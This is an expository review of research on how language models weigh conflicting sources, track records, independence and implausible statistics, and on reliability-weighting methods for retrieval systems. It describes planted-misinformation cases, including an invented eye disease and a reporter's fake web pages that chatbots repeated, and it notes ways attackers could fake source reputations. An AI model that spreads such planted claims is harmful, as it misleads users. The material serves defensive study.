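A model may correctly identify which source is independent but fail to use that information when it combines evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical claims, such as that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. For this claim, the models started with the main report of the STRIVE trial and then received either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked which of the two was independent, GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when a separate prompt asked GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

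GPT-5.5 made the same mistake on all three drugs in the original test. Three drugs are a small sample, and repeating the question shows only that the model makes the error consistently. Still, the model could clearly identify the shared trial, and a patient reading its summary would have thought that two trials supported the drug when only one did.

Counting each source only once can also be wrong, because a second report from the same source may add information. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate that if the correctness of a source's reports is correlated at 0.3, three agreeing reports provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones in their set-up. The later STRIVE analysis isn't a second trial, but it may well contain new details.

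### Track records that models recognise but don't use

The most direct evidence of a source's reliability is how often it has been right before. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios, many with two sources that disagree. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

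A source that was right in four of eight earlier reports has done no better than chance when only two answers are possible, so a model should follow the source with the better record. Swapping the two records should therefore reverse the model's choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't say which answer is correct when a conflict is unresolved, but by Bayes' rule the source with the better record is more likely to be right here, even with so few earlier reports.

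| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The effects are in percentage points, and the last column shows their size regardless of direction. Text order should have no effect, since it is only the order in which the reports appear in the prompt.

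All six models could identify the source with the better record, but the effect of the records on their answers ranged from none to a complete reversal. The order of the text affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers far more than the sources' records did. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to about 26, so the model could use them to some extent.

The independence column compares reports that trace back to separate original records with reports that share one. GPT-6 Sol does respond to copying, despite its low figure in this column. In a more direct test, whether two speakers relayed the same record or each had their own changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points and GPT-5.4's by 75. In the test behind the table, the sources' track records also varied, and GPT-6 Sol may have followed those instead.

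Some recent models can weigh sources' track records and independence well when the prompt states them plainly, but search results almost never include this information. For example, a model helping a tenant gets a letting agent's page, but not how many of the agent's last eight pages were correct.

### Credit for impossible statistics

A reader who doesn't know a source's track record can still judge whether its report makes sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice impossible statistics. Each trial was a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting figures for a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, presented an estimate in different ways across trials, including with no support, with a plausible method, with that method and valid statistics,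 and with that method and impossible statistics.

For example, the analyst might report 75% retention among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many customers, the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million customers.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence with an index:

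influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An influence of 0 means the model's estimate matches the other sources, and 1 means it matches the analyst's. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, again with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. The model called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still decided to "give significant weight" to the analysis.

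When no other source agreed with the analyst, adding valid statistics to a plausible method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. For example, if the method alone gave an influence of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.47. The next table compares this influence with how often each model named the specific flaw when it reviewed only the analyst's claim.

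| Model | Named the flaw: retention | Advertising | Disease | Influence, impossible statistics | Influence, valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
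| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The comparison slightly overstates the models' detection ability, because the prompt for reviewing a single claim asked for a statistical review, and with that prompt every model also criticised every valid claim.

The results also differed across the three subjects. The advertising flaw was a *p*-value too small for a trial in 14 regions. The models rarely recognised it even in isolation, so their missing it in a thread is unsurprising. On retention, where nearly all of them could name the flaw, they gave impossible statistics less credit. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 72% with valid statistics and 60% with either impossible statistics or none, although an analyst who reports an impossible interval arguably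 deserves less trust than one who reports no interval.

The disease results are the strongest evidence that models fail to discount sources whose flaws they can identify. The impossible statistic was a correlation of 0.97 between sewage measurements and clinical cases, well above what such noisy data allow. Opus named that flaw 96% of the time by itself, yet in the thread the analyst's share of influence was higher with the impossible correlation (84%) than with a valid one (75%).

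Models did discriminate in one case, giving a claim little more weight than a bare assertion when the analyst used technical language from an unsuitable statistical method. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models respond to whether an analysis reads like a credible one but don't check its numbers against its method.

They looked for the cause inside Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe trained to recognise suitable methods in one subject also worked in the others, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for valid numbers did little better than chance in the four-source thread, scoring 0.52 and 0.56, but scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models saw the claim alone. This suggests that the activations carry a signal about the numbers when the claim appears alone, but lose it when other sources are present.

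Those last two scores call for some caution because the probe often ranked the disease claims backwards, putting the valid statistics on the wrong side, and the scoring counted a consistent reversal as a success. The probes therefore found a difference within each subject, but not one general signal for "these numbers are impossible". A signal too complex for the probes to detect could also have remained in the thread.

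Pradhan and Goley also scrambled the text of the analyst's message inside Qwen and restored it one layer at a time to find where the message affected the estimate. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical patterns. Prompts that asked for checks didn't solve the problem because they tended to lower trust in valid statistics too.

### Two planted stories

In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two fake preprints (research papers posted before peer review). The preprints contained obvious signs that they were fake. Chatbots nevertheless repeated the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that these chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which even recommended seeing a specialist.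 Someone who asked about sore, itchy eyes after a long time at a screen might have been told they had bixonimania, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

The chatbots may have found the fake preprints through search or learned about them in training, so this isn't purely a case of trusting a tool's output. People made the same mistake, and a journal had to retract a paper that cited the preprints.

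The second story definitely involved the live web. Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (2026), a partial reprint of a BBC article, describes how a reporter published a made-up article about hot-dog eating. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes flagged it as a possible joke, so the reporter added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while they seemed to treat it as more credible. The added sentence should not have affected its credibility, because a prankster can write it as easily as an honest author. The reporter then got similar results with an invented list of the best hula-hooping traffic police.

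The models presumably had no competing source to prefer, because nobody else had ranked traffic police by their hula-hooping. Ranking publishers helps little when a search finds only one. The models could still have told users that the answer came from a single personal website.

### Is trust in institutions a sensible default?

An institution often has better access to a fact than anyone else. A civil registry records dates of birth, and a city council writes the rule on rent notices. Institutions also tend to have procedures for correcting errors and a reputation to lose. If a model has no other information about the two sources, it will probably be right more often by trusting the registry over @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues think institutional trust is generally good.

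Companies can lobby or capture an agency, and people with little power may know things that official accounts leave out. Expertise can also matter more than the type of source. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed ranking of newspapers above individuals would wrongly put *Pravda* first.

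A more serious problem is that a model usually sees only signs that a page comes from an institution, and some of those signs are easy to fake. Suppose 60% of true pages on a subject look official and 10% of false ones do. True pages are then six times as likely as false ones to look official, a likelihood ratio of 6. If people who plant false pages learn that models respond to an official look and give it to half of the false pages, the ratio falls to 1.2. A model that keeps using the old ratio will become easier to fool.

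A web address on a government domain is better evidence than a letterhead, and a record of verified reports is better than a follower count. Circulation may reflect a newspaper's resources, but popular sources aren't necessarily accurate, and follower counts are easy to inflate. A reference is also weak evidence if nobody opens it. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged models' answers and cited sources that the models couldn't check. Five of the seven models gave in more readily when users cited sources than when they simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling valid corrections from false ones.

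When two sources are otherwise equal, a model can reasonably prefer an institution, as long as it can confirm who published the page and defers to better evidence about the particular claim. Current models defer to better evidence inconsistently. Some ignore a better track record, and a duplicated post can be enough to overturn their preference for an institution.

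## How can sources be weighted by reliability?

If models don't weigh their sources well, a developer can do part of the weighing for them. Search software can rank pages by reliability as well as relevance, attach a reliability score to each page, or collect an answer from every source and take a vote weighted by reliability. Each approach needs a reliability score for every source and a sensible way to combine the scores.

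### The best weights for independent sources

Suppose the tenant wants to know whether their landlord holds a licence. The city's register gives "no", and it is right 90% of the time on such questions. Five posts on a local forum give "yes", and each is right 60% of the time. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule for this kind of contest in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount. If the question has two possible answers and the sources err independently, each source should get a vote with the weight

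*w* = log(*r*/(1 − *r*))

where *r* is its reliability. The answer with the larger total wins. This is Bayes' rule in another form, because *r*/(1 − *r*) is the source's likelihood ratio and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios.

The register's ratio is 9 to 1, so its weight is 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9. Each post has a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. Five posts add up to 2.03, so the register narrowly outweighs them and has a 54% chance of being right. A sixth post raises the forum's total to 2.43 and changes the answer to "yes". But if all six posts are copies of one, together they count for only 0.41, and the odds that the register is right are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

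A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". A source that was right 20 times out of 20 would get an infinite weight, and no number of other sources could overrule it. Anyone who estimates reliability from a short record therefore has to keep the estimate below 100%.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting*, a 2025 paper on combining the answers of language models, extends the rule to *K* options. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*r*/(1 − *r*)). With five options, the register's weight is 3.58 and each post's is 1.79, so just two agreeing posts tie with the register. Independence therefore matters even more with several options than on yes-or-no questions.

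### Weights assigned in advance

The simplest way to set reliability weights is to choose them by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did this for 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). They gave peer-reviewed papers a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. For each question, their software found the 15 documents closest in meaning to it, multiplied each document's similarity score by its weight, and kept the top five.

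Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if its claims were false. The researchers had also planted ten documents with false medical claims in the collection, and these provide a better test. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two.

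That is a weak result for an easy version of the problem, in which every planted document was accurately labeled as AI-generated or user-generated text. When the researchers gave planted documents more respectable labels, the software had more trouble keeping them out. A table of source types can help only to the extent that the software can identify each source's type.

A developer can also have a second model assign the weights. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, break each document into single facts, such as who founded a company, and have a language model rate the credibility of each one. The software then combines that rating with the fact's relevance to the question. Rating single facts makes sense because an otherwise accurate page can contain a false sentence. But the evaluating model bases its ratings on what it learned in training, so it could give a low rating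 to an accurate report of a recent change in the law. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object to this general approach for much the same reason, because documents are retrieved to supply what the model doesn't know.

### Weights estimated from agreement

Statisticians can estimate how reliable sources are without knowing any of the right answers. Because reliable sources tend to give right answers, a program can guess either the answers or the sources' reliability, use that guess to estimate the other, and repeat. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) describes the classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method uses the pattern of agreement among the members of a group to estimate how often each one errs.

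Hwang and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. For each source, a model searches only that source's documents and answers a set of test questions, or replies that it doesn't know. Software then groups the answers that mean the same thing and runs these steps:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and provisionally accept the answer with the most.
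3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Convert each score *s* to a new weight, *Ns* − 1, where *N* is the number of possible answers. Return to step 2 until the weights settle.

Suppose five sources answer ten yes-or-no questions. A and B get all ten right. C, D and E each get four wrong. All three miss question 10, and each also misses three questions that the other four sources get right.

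| Source | Matches, first round | New weight | Matches, second round | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| C, D and E (each) | 7 of 10 | 0.4 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |

In the first round, C, D and E outvote A and B on question 10, so the program accepts the wrong answer. But C, D and E lose weight for their mistakes on other questions. In the second round, A and B have a combined weight of 1.6, against 1.2 for the other three, so the program switches to the right answer. It then finds every source's true accuracy without being given the answers.

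Now suppose that C, D and E are copies of one another and get the same four questions wrong. They win those four votes by three to two, so each scores ten out of ten, while A and B score six. The program has ranked the sources backwards, and further rounds only reinforce the mistake.

The weights in step 4 also roughly track the ideal logarithmic ones for mediocre sources but are too low for very good ones. On a yes-or-no question, the register would get 0.8 and each forum post 0.2, so five posts would outweigh the register when it should narrowly outweigh them.

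Hwang and colleagues tested their method on simulated sources of varying quality, where it consistently beat a plain majority vote. They also tested it on real sources, checking claims by two politicians and one breaking-news account on X against Google News.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
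| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close enough to be useful, but they describe only the claims in the sample. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which tends to pick doubtful ones. Those claims also have plenty of news coverage, which may include the fact-checks themselves. The method judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly, but 80% of the X account's. The account's recent posts had less coverage to check against, and Hwang and colleagues expect specialised topics to be hard for the same reason.

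Google researchers had already tried something similar on a far larger scale. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. The results differed sharply from PageRank, Google's score for a page based on the links pointing to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. The researchers also reviewed 100 sites with very high accuracy scores by hand and found 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank.

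Much of their work was on separating a page's errors from the errors of the software that read it. In one of their examples, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. Five extraction programs, some of them inaccurate, read the pages and report each answer 12 times. Counting those reports makes the two answers look equally well supported and makes accurate pages look unreliable. A language model would make the same mistake if it misread an ordinance and then trusted the city's website less.

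*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster but cruder form of agreement. It converts each retrieved document to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distances between documents. It assumes that the squared distance between two documents is the sum of their squared distances from an ideal true document. Suppose the squared distance is 2 between documents 1 and 2, and 5 between document 3 and each of the others. Then the squared distance from the ideal document is 1 for documents 1 and 2, and 4 for document 3. A document's credibility is the inverse of that squared distance, so document 3 gets a quarter of the credibility of each of the others.

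This method needs no test questions or history, and it improved most of the results that Adila and colleagues report. Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of real search questions rose from 59.7% to 64.3%. But similarity of meaning is a rough proxy for truth. Two pages on rent increases that differ only in the number of days would be almost equally similar to every other page, so the method is probably better at demoting irrelevant pages than false ones. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it can also favour unreliable documents when they are the majority.

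### Weights learned from feedback

If somebody tells the system which answers were right, it doesn't have to rely on agreement. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) start every source with the same score. After each answer, their software estimates how much each retrieved document contributed to it. The score of the document's source rises by that amount if the answer was correct and falls by that amount if it wasn't. The scores then influence which documents the model sees next time.

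One test of weighting sources by reliability used six sources, five of them corrupted to different degrees. As the test went on, the clean source's share of the retrieved documents rose from about 40% to over 80%. With a small Llama model, accuracy rose from 30.6% to between 42.7% and 49.9%, depending on how the software measured contributions. The same model scored 44.2% when all the sources were clean.

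In a second test, each source held different documents, and the same model gained at most two points. The cleanest source often lacked the page needed to answer the question, but its high score still moved its irrelevant pages up the list. Ranking by reliability alone also reduced the gains in the first test, lowering accuracy to about 34%. Hwang and colleagues found the same problem. With 1,000 sources, consulting the four most reliable gave 68.9% accuracy, while consulting the four most reliable that had something relevant gave 76.8%.

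Another drawback of adding and subtracting points is that the total depends on how often a source is used. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, a source that is right 60% of the time over 1,000 answers earns 200 points, while one that is right 95% of the time over 20 answers earns 18. An average would avoid this, but it would be unreliable for sources with few answers.

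Feedback is scarce, so Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use feedback on one document to adjust the trust scores of others. Their software links documents that support or contradict each other, then looks for the scores between 0 and 1 that best fit the links and the feedback. Two documents that support each other should have similar scores, and the scores of two that contradict each other should add up to 1. If a user confirms the city's ordinance, a blog that contradicts it loses trust, and so does a second blog that supports the first.

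With feedback on 30% of the documents, promoting the approved documents and removing the rejected ones raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 31% to 36%. Spreading the feedback raised it to 49%. Part of that gain came from using simulated publishers that each produced only true documents or only false ones, so one rating showed whether all of a publisher's documents were true. Without those publisher links, accuracy was 44%, which is probably a better guide to how well the method works. The method also tolerates bad feedback well, and in a related test it still helped when 40% of the ratings were wrong.

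### Retrieval, generation or the final vote

A weight can affect which documents the model reads, how it uses them, or how the system combines several answers. Li and Chen compared the first two approaches with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half of the test questions had planted false documents.

| Where the trust scores were used | True documents in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 54% | 28% |
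| In the prompt | 54% | 35% |
| In the ranking | 87% | 41% |
| In both | 88% | 46% |

Keeping a false page away from the model helped more than warning the model about it. Labels did even less for Yang and colleagues, who attached them to the false search results in their study of overreliance. This table gives the average adoption rate for six models:

| Label | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
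| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| High reliability | 74.9% |
| Low reliability | 70.3% |

A reliability of 0.10 means that nine results in ten are wrong. These models could answer about half of the questions unaided, so if they had believed the label, the adoption rate should have fallen below roughly 50%. But it fell by only four points, and a score of 0.95 also lowered it by nearly two. Some of the drop therefore came from the presence of a label, whatever its value, or from the accompanying instruction to consider labels. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounts for more than half of the average drop at 0.10. Verbal labels worked slightly better than numeric ones, and all six models adopted fewer false results under "Low" than under "High".

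Li and Chen's models probably benefited more from the scores because their prompts could contain both a trusted page and a distrusted one. In Yang and colleagues' test, the search results all supported the same false answer, so a "Low" label gave the model a reason to doubt them but no better source to use.

Instead of labelling a document's credibility, a developer with access to a model's internals can reduce the model's attention to the document, which is how strongly the document's words influence the next word the model generates. Adila and colleagues compared this method with labels of low, medium and high credibility. For Mistral 7B, the labels did better on every question set, though the labelled version also had the advantage of combining several answers.

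Voting takes the decision away from the model. Hwang and colleagues' system gets a separate answer from each source and adds up the weights behind each answer, so a "Low" source has only as much influence as its weight allows. But this requires short answers that software can match, and at least one model call per source. Consulting only the four most reliable sources with relevant information cut the number of calls from 1,000 to about nine per question and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

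These results suggest that ranking is the best place to start, but it can hide useful disagreement. If the software drops every letting agent's blog in favour of the city's website, the tenant's model won't receive the three recent blogs that contradict a page from 2022. It makes sense to demote weak sources when strong ones are available, but to keep at least one dissenting page when the stakes are high.

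### Copies and wrong majorities

The most serious objection to weighting is that it fails when sources are copied, but a developer can remove the copies first. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which a false claim came with ten copies, and showed language models either every report or only one from each group of copies. Removing the copies reduced the models' acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, and of true claims by at most 4.2 points.

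This works only if the software recognises the copies. A detector that compared runs of five words found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues then counted how many names and numbers in the later report were new. This method caught 91% of the rewrites by one model, phi4, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one, because journalists who rework a press release usually add their own details.

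Even a good copy detector isn't enough if the system only counts sources. A rule that accepted any claim from two apparently separate groups let in 57% of the copied lies. A detector that catches 92% of copies has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies, and a single missed copy passes as a second source. Nobody has a good answer yet to sites that agree on a lie and write it up separately, since there are no copies to remove.

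The same problem affects sub-agents. Berti-Equille asked 13 agents built on five base models to answer 160 exam questions. Six of the agents, the largest group, were built on Llama 3.2 and were right less than half the time. Methods in the tradition of Dawid and Skene rated this group the most reliable because its members agreed with one another. These methods did worse than a simple majority vote. Berti-Equille's method divides each agent's vote by the number of agents that share its base model or usually give the same answers. It got 71.6% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% for the majority vote. On 10,000 questions, its lead was only about three percentage points.

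Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying, but a program can discount agents for them only if it can tell which answers are mistakes. When the copies are in the majority, their wrong answers look right, so the program fails to discount them.

Across 2,852 combinations of agents, discounting helped when the largest group of similar agents was weaker than the rest and hurt when that group was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no way to tell these situations apart without knowing some correct answers. But using whichever agent scored best on just 20 labelled questions beat every voting method on three of the four question sets. Twenty questions are too few to tell an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 76% of the time, but plenty to tell either from one that is right 45% of the time. Dong and colleagues also found that starting from known facts, instead of from a default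 score, roughly halved the squared error of their estimates.

A developer who plans to weight sources should first spend an afternoon checking some of the sources' answers. If nobody can check them, the developer can fall back on how much the sources agree with each other.

### Specialists, newcomers and impostors

A source can be more reliable on some subjects than on others, so it helps to score it separately on each. Dong and colleagues scored websites separately for each kind of fact where they had enough data. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory for groups of agents that also scores sources by subject, partly for security. Reputation scores give people a reason to impersonate trusted sources, and separate scores prevent a good reputation in one subject from counting in another.

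However, splitting a site's record by subject leaves less evidence for each score. A site with 40 checked claims across ten subjects averages four per subject, and if it is right 80% of the time, it has a 41% chance of getting all four right. Dong and colleagues set a minimum of five facts and merged pages that had fewer with other pages from the same website.

A new source has no track record, so a system has to choose its starting score. Dong and colleagues started every source at 0.8, while Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown ones 0.35. Reid would have been comfortable with the higher score and Hume with the lower one. A low starting score tends to stay low. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their weights change with feedback, blogs, user-generated pages, AI-generated pages and unknown sources never reached the top five, so their weights never changed. A system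 can avoid this by occasionally consulting a low-rated source and checking what it finds. It could also use Li and Chen's links, which let a new page gain trust by supporting a trusted one before anybody has rated it. Someone planting false information could exploit this by copying a trusted page and changing one figure.

Attackers also have a reason to steal or fake a good score. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacked account could spread false claims under a reliable name until the next update. Even then, a score that averages all past claims changes slowly. A source with 190 correct claims out of 200 is 95% reliable, and after ten deliberate lies it is still 90.5% reliable, which gives it slightly more weight than the register of landlords had. It would help to count recent claims more heavily and to require confirmation for high-stakes decisions, however good the source's record.

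A source can also earn a good record by stating trivial facts. Of the 100 highly rated sites that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 12 offered too few substantial facts. One was a Hindi film site that mostly stated that its films are in Hindi. They suggest giving less credit for facts that hardly vary.

### Who decides the ranking?

Whoever sets the scores has a good deal of power over what users read. Lu and colleagues worry that a central administrator could favour certain sources, so their system keeps the scores on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can alter. Each update costs one to three cents, and anyone can trace it back to the question that prompted it. The ledger guards against secret tampering by an administrator but not against dishonest feedback from users.

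Scores based on checked claims are easier to defend than scores based on a publisher's type or reputation, but someone still has to choose what to check the claims against. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a public database of facts, and Hwang and colleagues used PolitiFact. Few people will dispute the reference for birth dates or notice periods, but many will for political claims, and a ranking built on one fact-checker's verdicts is open to every objection to that fact-checker. The best a developer can do is probably to limit such scores to questions with a checkable answer and publish the claims behind them. The owner of a website with a low score could then contest particular claims, which a blogger can't do with a table that gives all blogs 0.50.

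## Can a model be taught to doubt only what deserves doubt?

Ranking and labelling sources keeps some but not all false pages away from a model, so researchers have also tried to make models themselves more careful. They have used instructions, further training, direct changes to internal activations, and small programs that decide when to trust a tool. Any of these can look successful in a test that contains only false tool results, because a model that ignored every result would get a perfect score.

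A fair test measures both how much less often the model accepts false tool results and how much accuracy it loses when the results are correct. A selectively sceptical model accepts fewer false results without losing accuracy on correct ones, while blanket scepticism sacrifices that accuracy. Some experiments measure only one of these effects. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models adopted far fewer false sentences when told to use their own knowledge, but every sentence in the test was false, so we can't tell how many true ones they would have rejected.

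### The break-even point for a sceptical prompt

Yang and colleagues measured both sides in their study of overreliance. They added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models:

- Compare: check the tool's result against what you already know, and base the answer on that comparison.
- Verify: if the result conflicts with what you know, run one substantially different check.
- Disclose: if the evidence conflicts, tell the user what each side claims and which claim you used.

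Each cell below gives accuracy when the returns were correct, then the adoption rate when they were false but plausible. For the sub-agent, accuracy is the share of summaries that stated the document's main claim correctly.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2%, 75.4% | 90.9%, 67.6% | 94.2%, 70.0% | 93.3%, 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1%, 39.0% | 63.7%, 29.3% | 69.9%, 35.2% | 66.4%, 38.0% |
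| Code executor | 99.8%, 40.2% | 100.0%, 31.2% | 99.9%, 30.4% | 99.9%, 38.6% |

In search, the compare instruction cut adoption by 7.8 points and accuracy by 3.3. Suppose that a share *f* of returns is false and that both kinds of error do equal harm. The instruction is worth using when

7.8 × *f* > 3.3 × (1 − *f*)

which means when *f* is above 3.3/11.1, or about 30%. Few search engines are that bad. If one search in 50 returned a falsehood, the instruction would prevent one or two errors in every 1,000 questions and cause about 32.

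The true break-even point is probably higher. A model that avoids the planted answer may still give another wrong answer, so accuracy may rise by less than the 7.8-point drop in adoption. The models also ran their own searches, so they didn't see the planted answer on the same questions each time. With the compare instruction, GPT-5.4-mini saw the planted answer on 85 additional questions and adopted it on only 13 of them, which made its adoption rate look much better. On questions where the planted answer appeared both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by an average of 5.3 points across the six models, which puts the break-even point at 38%.

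The break-even point depends on how harmful repeating a falsehood is compared with losing a correct answer. If it is ten times as harmful, the original figures give a break-even point of about 4%. For the break-even point to be one false return in 50, repeating a falsehood would have to be about 21 times as harmful.

Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from one model. Qwen3-30B fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five lost 0.1 points on average. The planted answer reached Qwen on only 49% of questions, down from 90%, so it had probably stopped searching for many of them. Its accuracy is consistent with this. Qwen answered 42% of questions correctly without search, so if it searched for half and answered the rest from memory, it would get about two-thirds right, or a little more if it skipped searching mainly on questions it could answer from memory. Qwen repeated the planted answer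 on 38% of all questions, down from 74%, but most of that drop came from searching less often rather than from greater vigilance.

The compare instruction worked best where a model's own knowledge is most reliable. For facts that never change, it cut adoption by 12.6 points and accuracy by 1.7, which gives a break-even point of 12%. For fast-changing facts, it cut adoption by 4.3 points and accuracy by 3.6, which gives a break-even point of 46%. A developer who uses this instruction should therefore restrict it to questions whose answers are unlikely to have changed.

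The verify instruction is a better default. It cut adoption in search by 5.4 points with no loss of accuracy, so it helps however rare false returns are, though it probably requires extra tool calls. It probably does better partly because it applies only when a result conflicts with the model's existing knowledge, so it doesn't affect most correct results. The experiment may understate its value, because the test software falsified the follow-up searches too, while in ordinary use a second source might have the right answer.

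Its effect varied a lot between models. In search, it clearly helped GPT-OSS-20B and Muse-Glimmer-30B but did little for Gemma-4-31B or GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-nano became no more resistant to false search results, but its adoption of false code results fell from 60.4% to 31.3%.

The disclose instruction, which asks models to be open about conflicts, had little effect on adoption. This is unsurprising, since it concerns what to tell the user. Oddly, it seemed to make Muse more trusting of true and false claims alike when a sub-agent summarised documents. Muse repeated 83.1% of the true claims, up from 75.1%, but also 61.5% of the false ones, up from 49.9%.

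### Telling the model what to look for

A more specific instruction might help a model doubt the right things. Pradhan and Goley tested this on the message threads in which an analyst supports an estimate with valid or impossible statistics. Telling models to think carefully and evaluate every source critically had almost no effect. A stronger prompt told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the strongest listed the exact checks to make, including how wide a confidence interval should be.

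The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist, on the same scale as before, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Model | Impossible statistics: no prompt | Impossible: checklist | Valid statistics: no prompt | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
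| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

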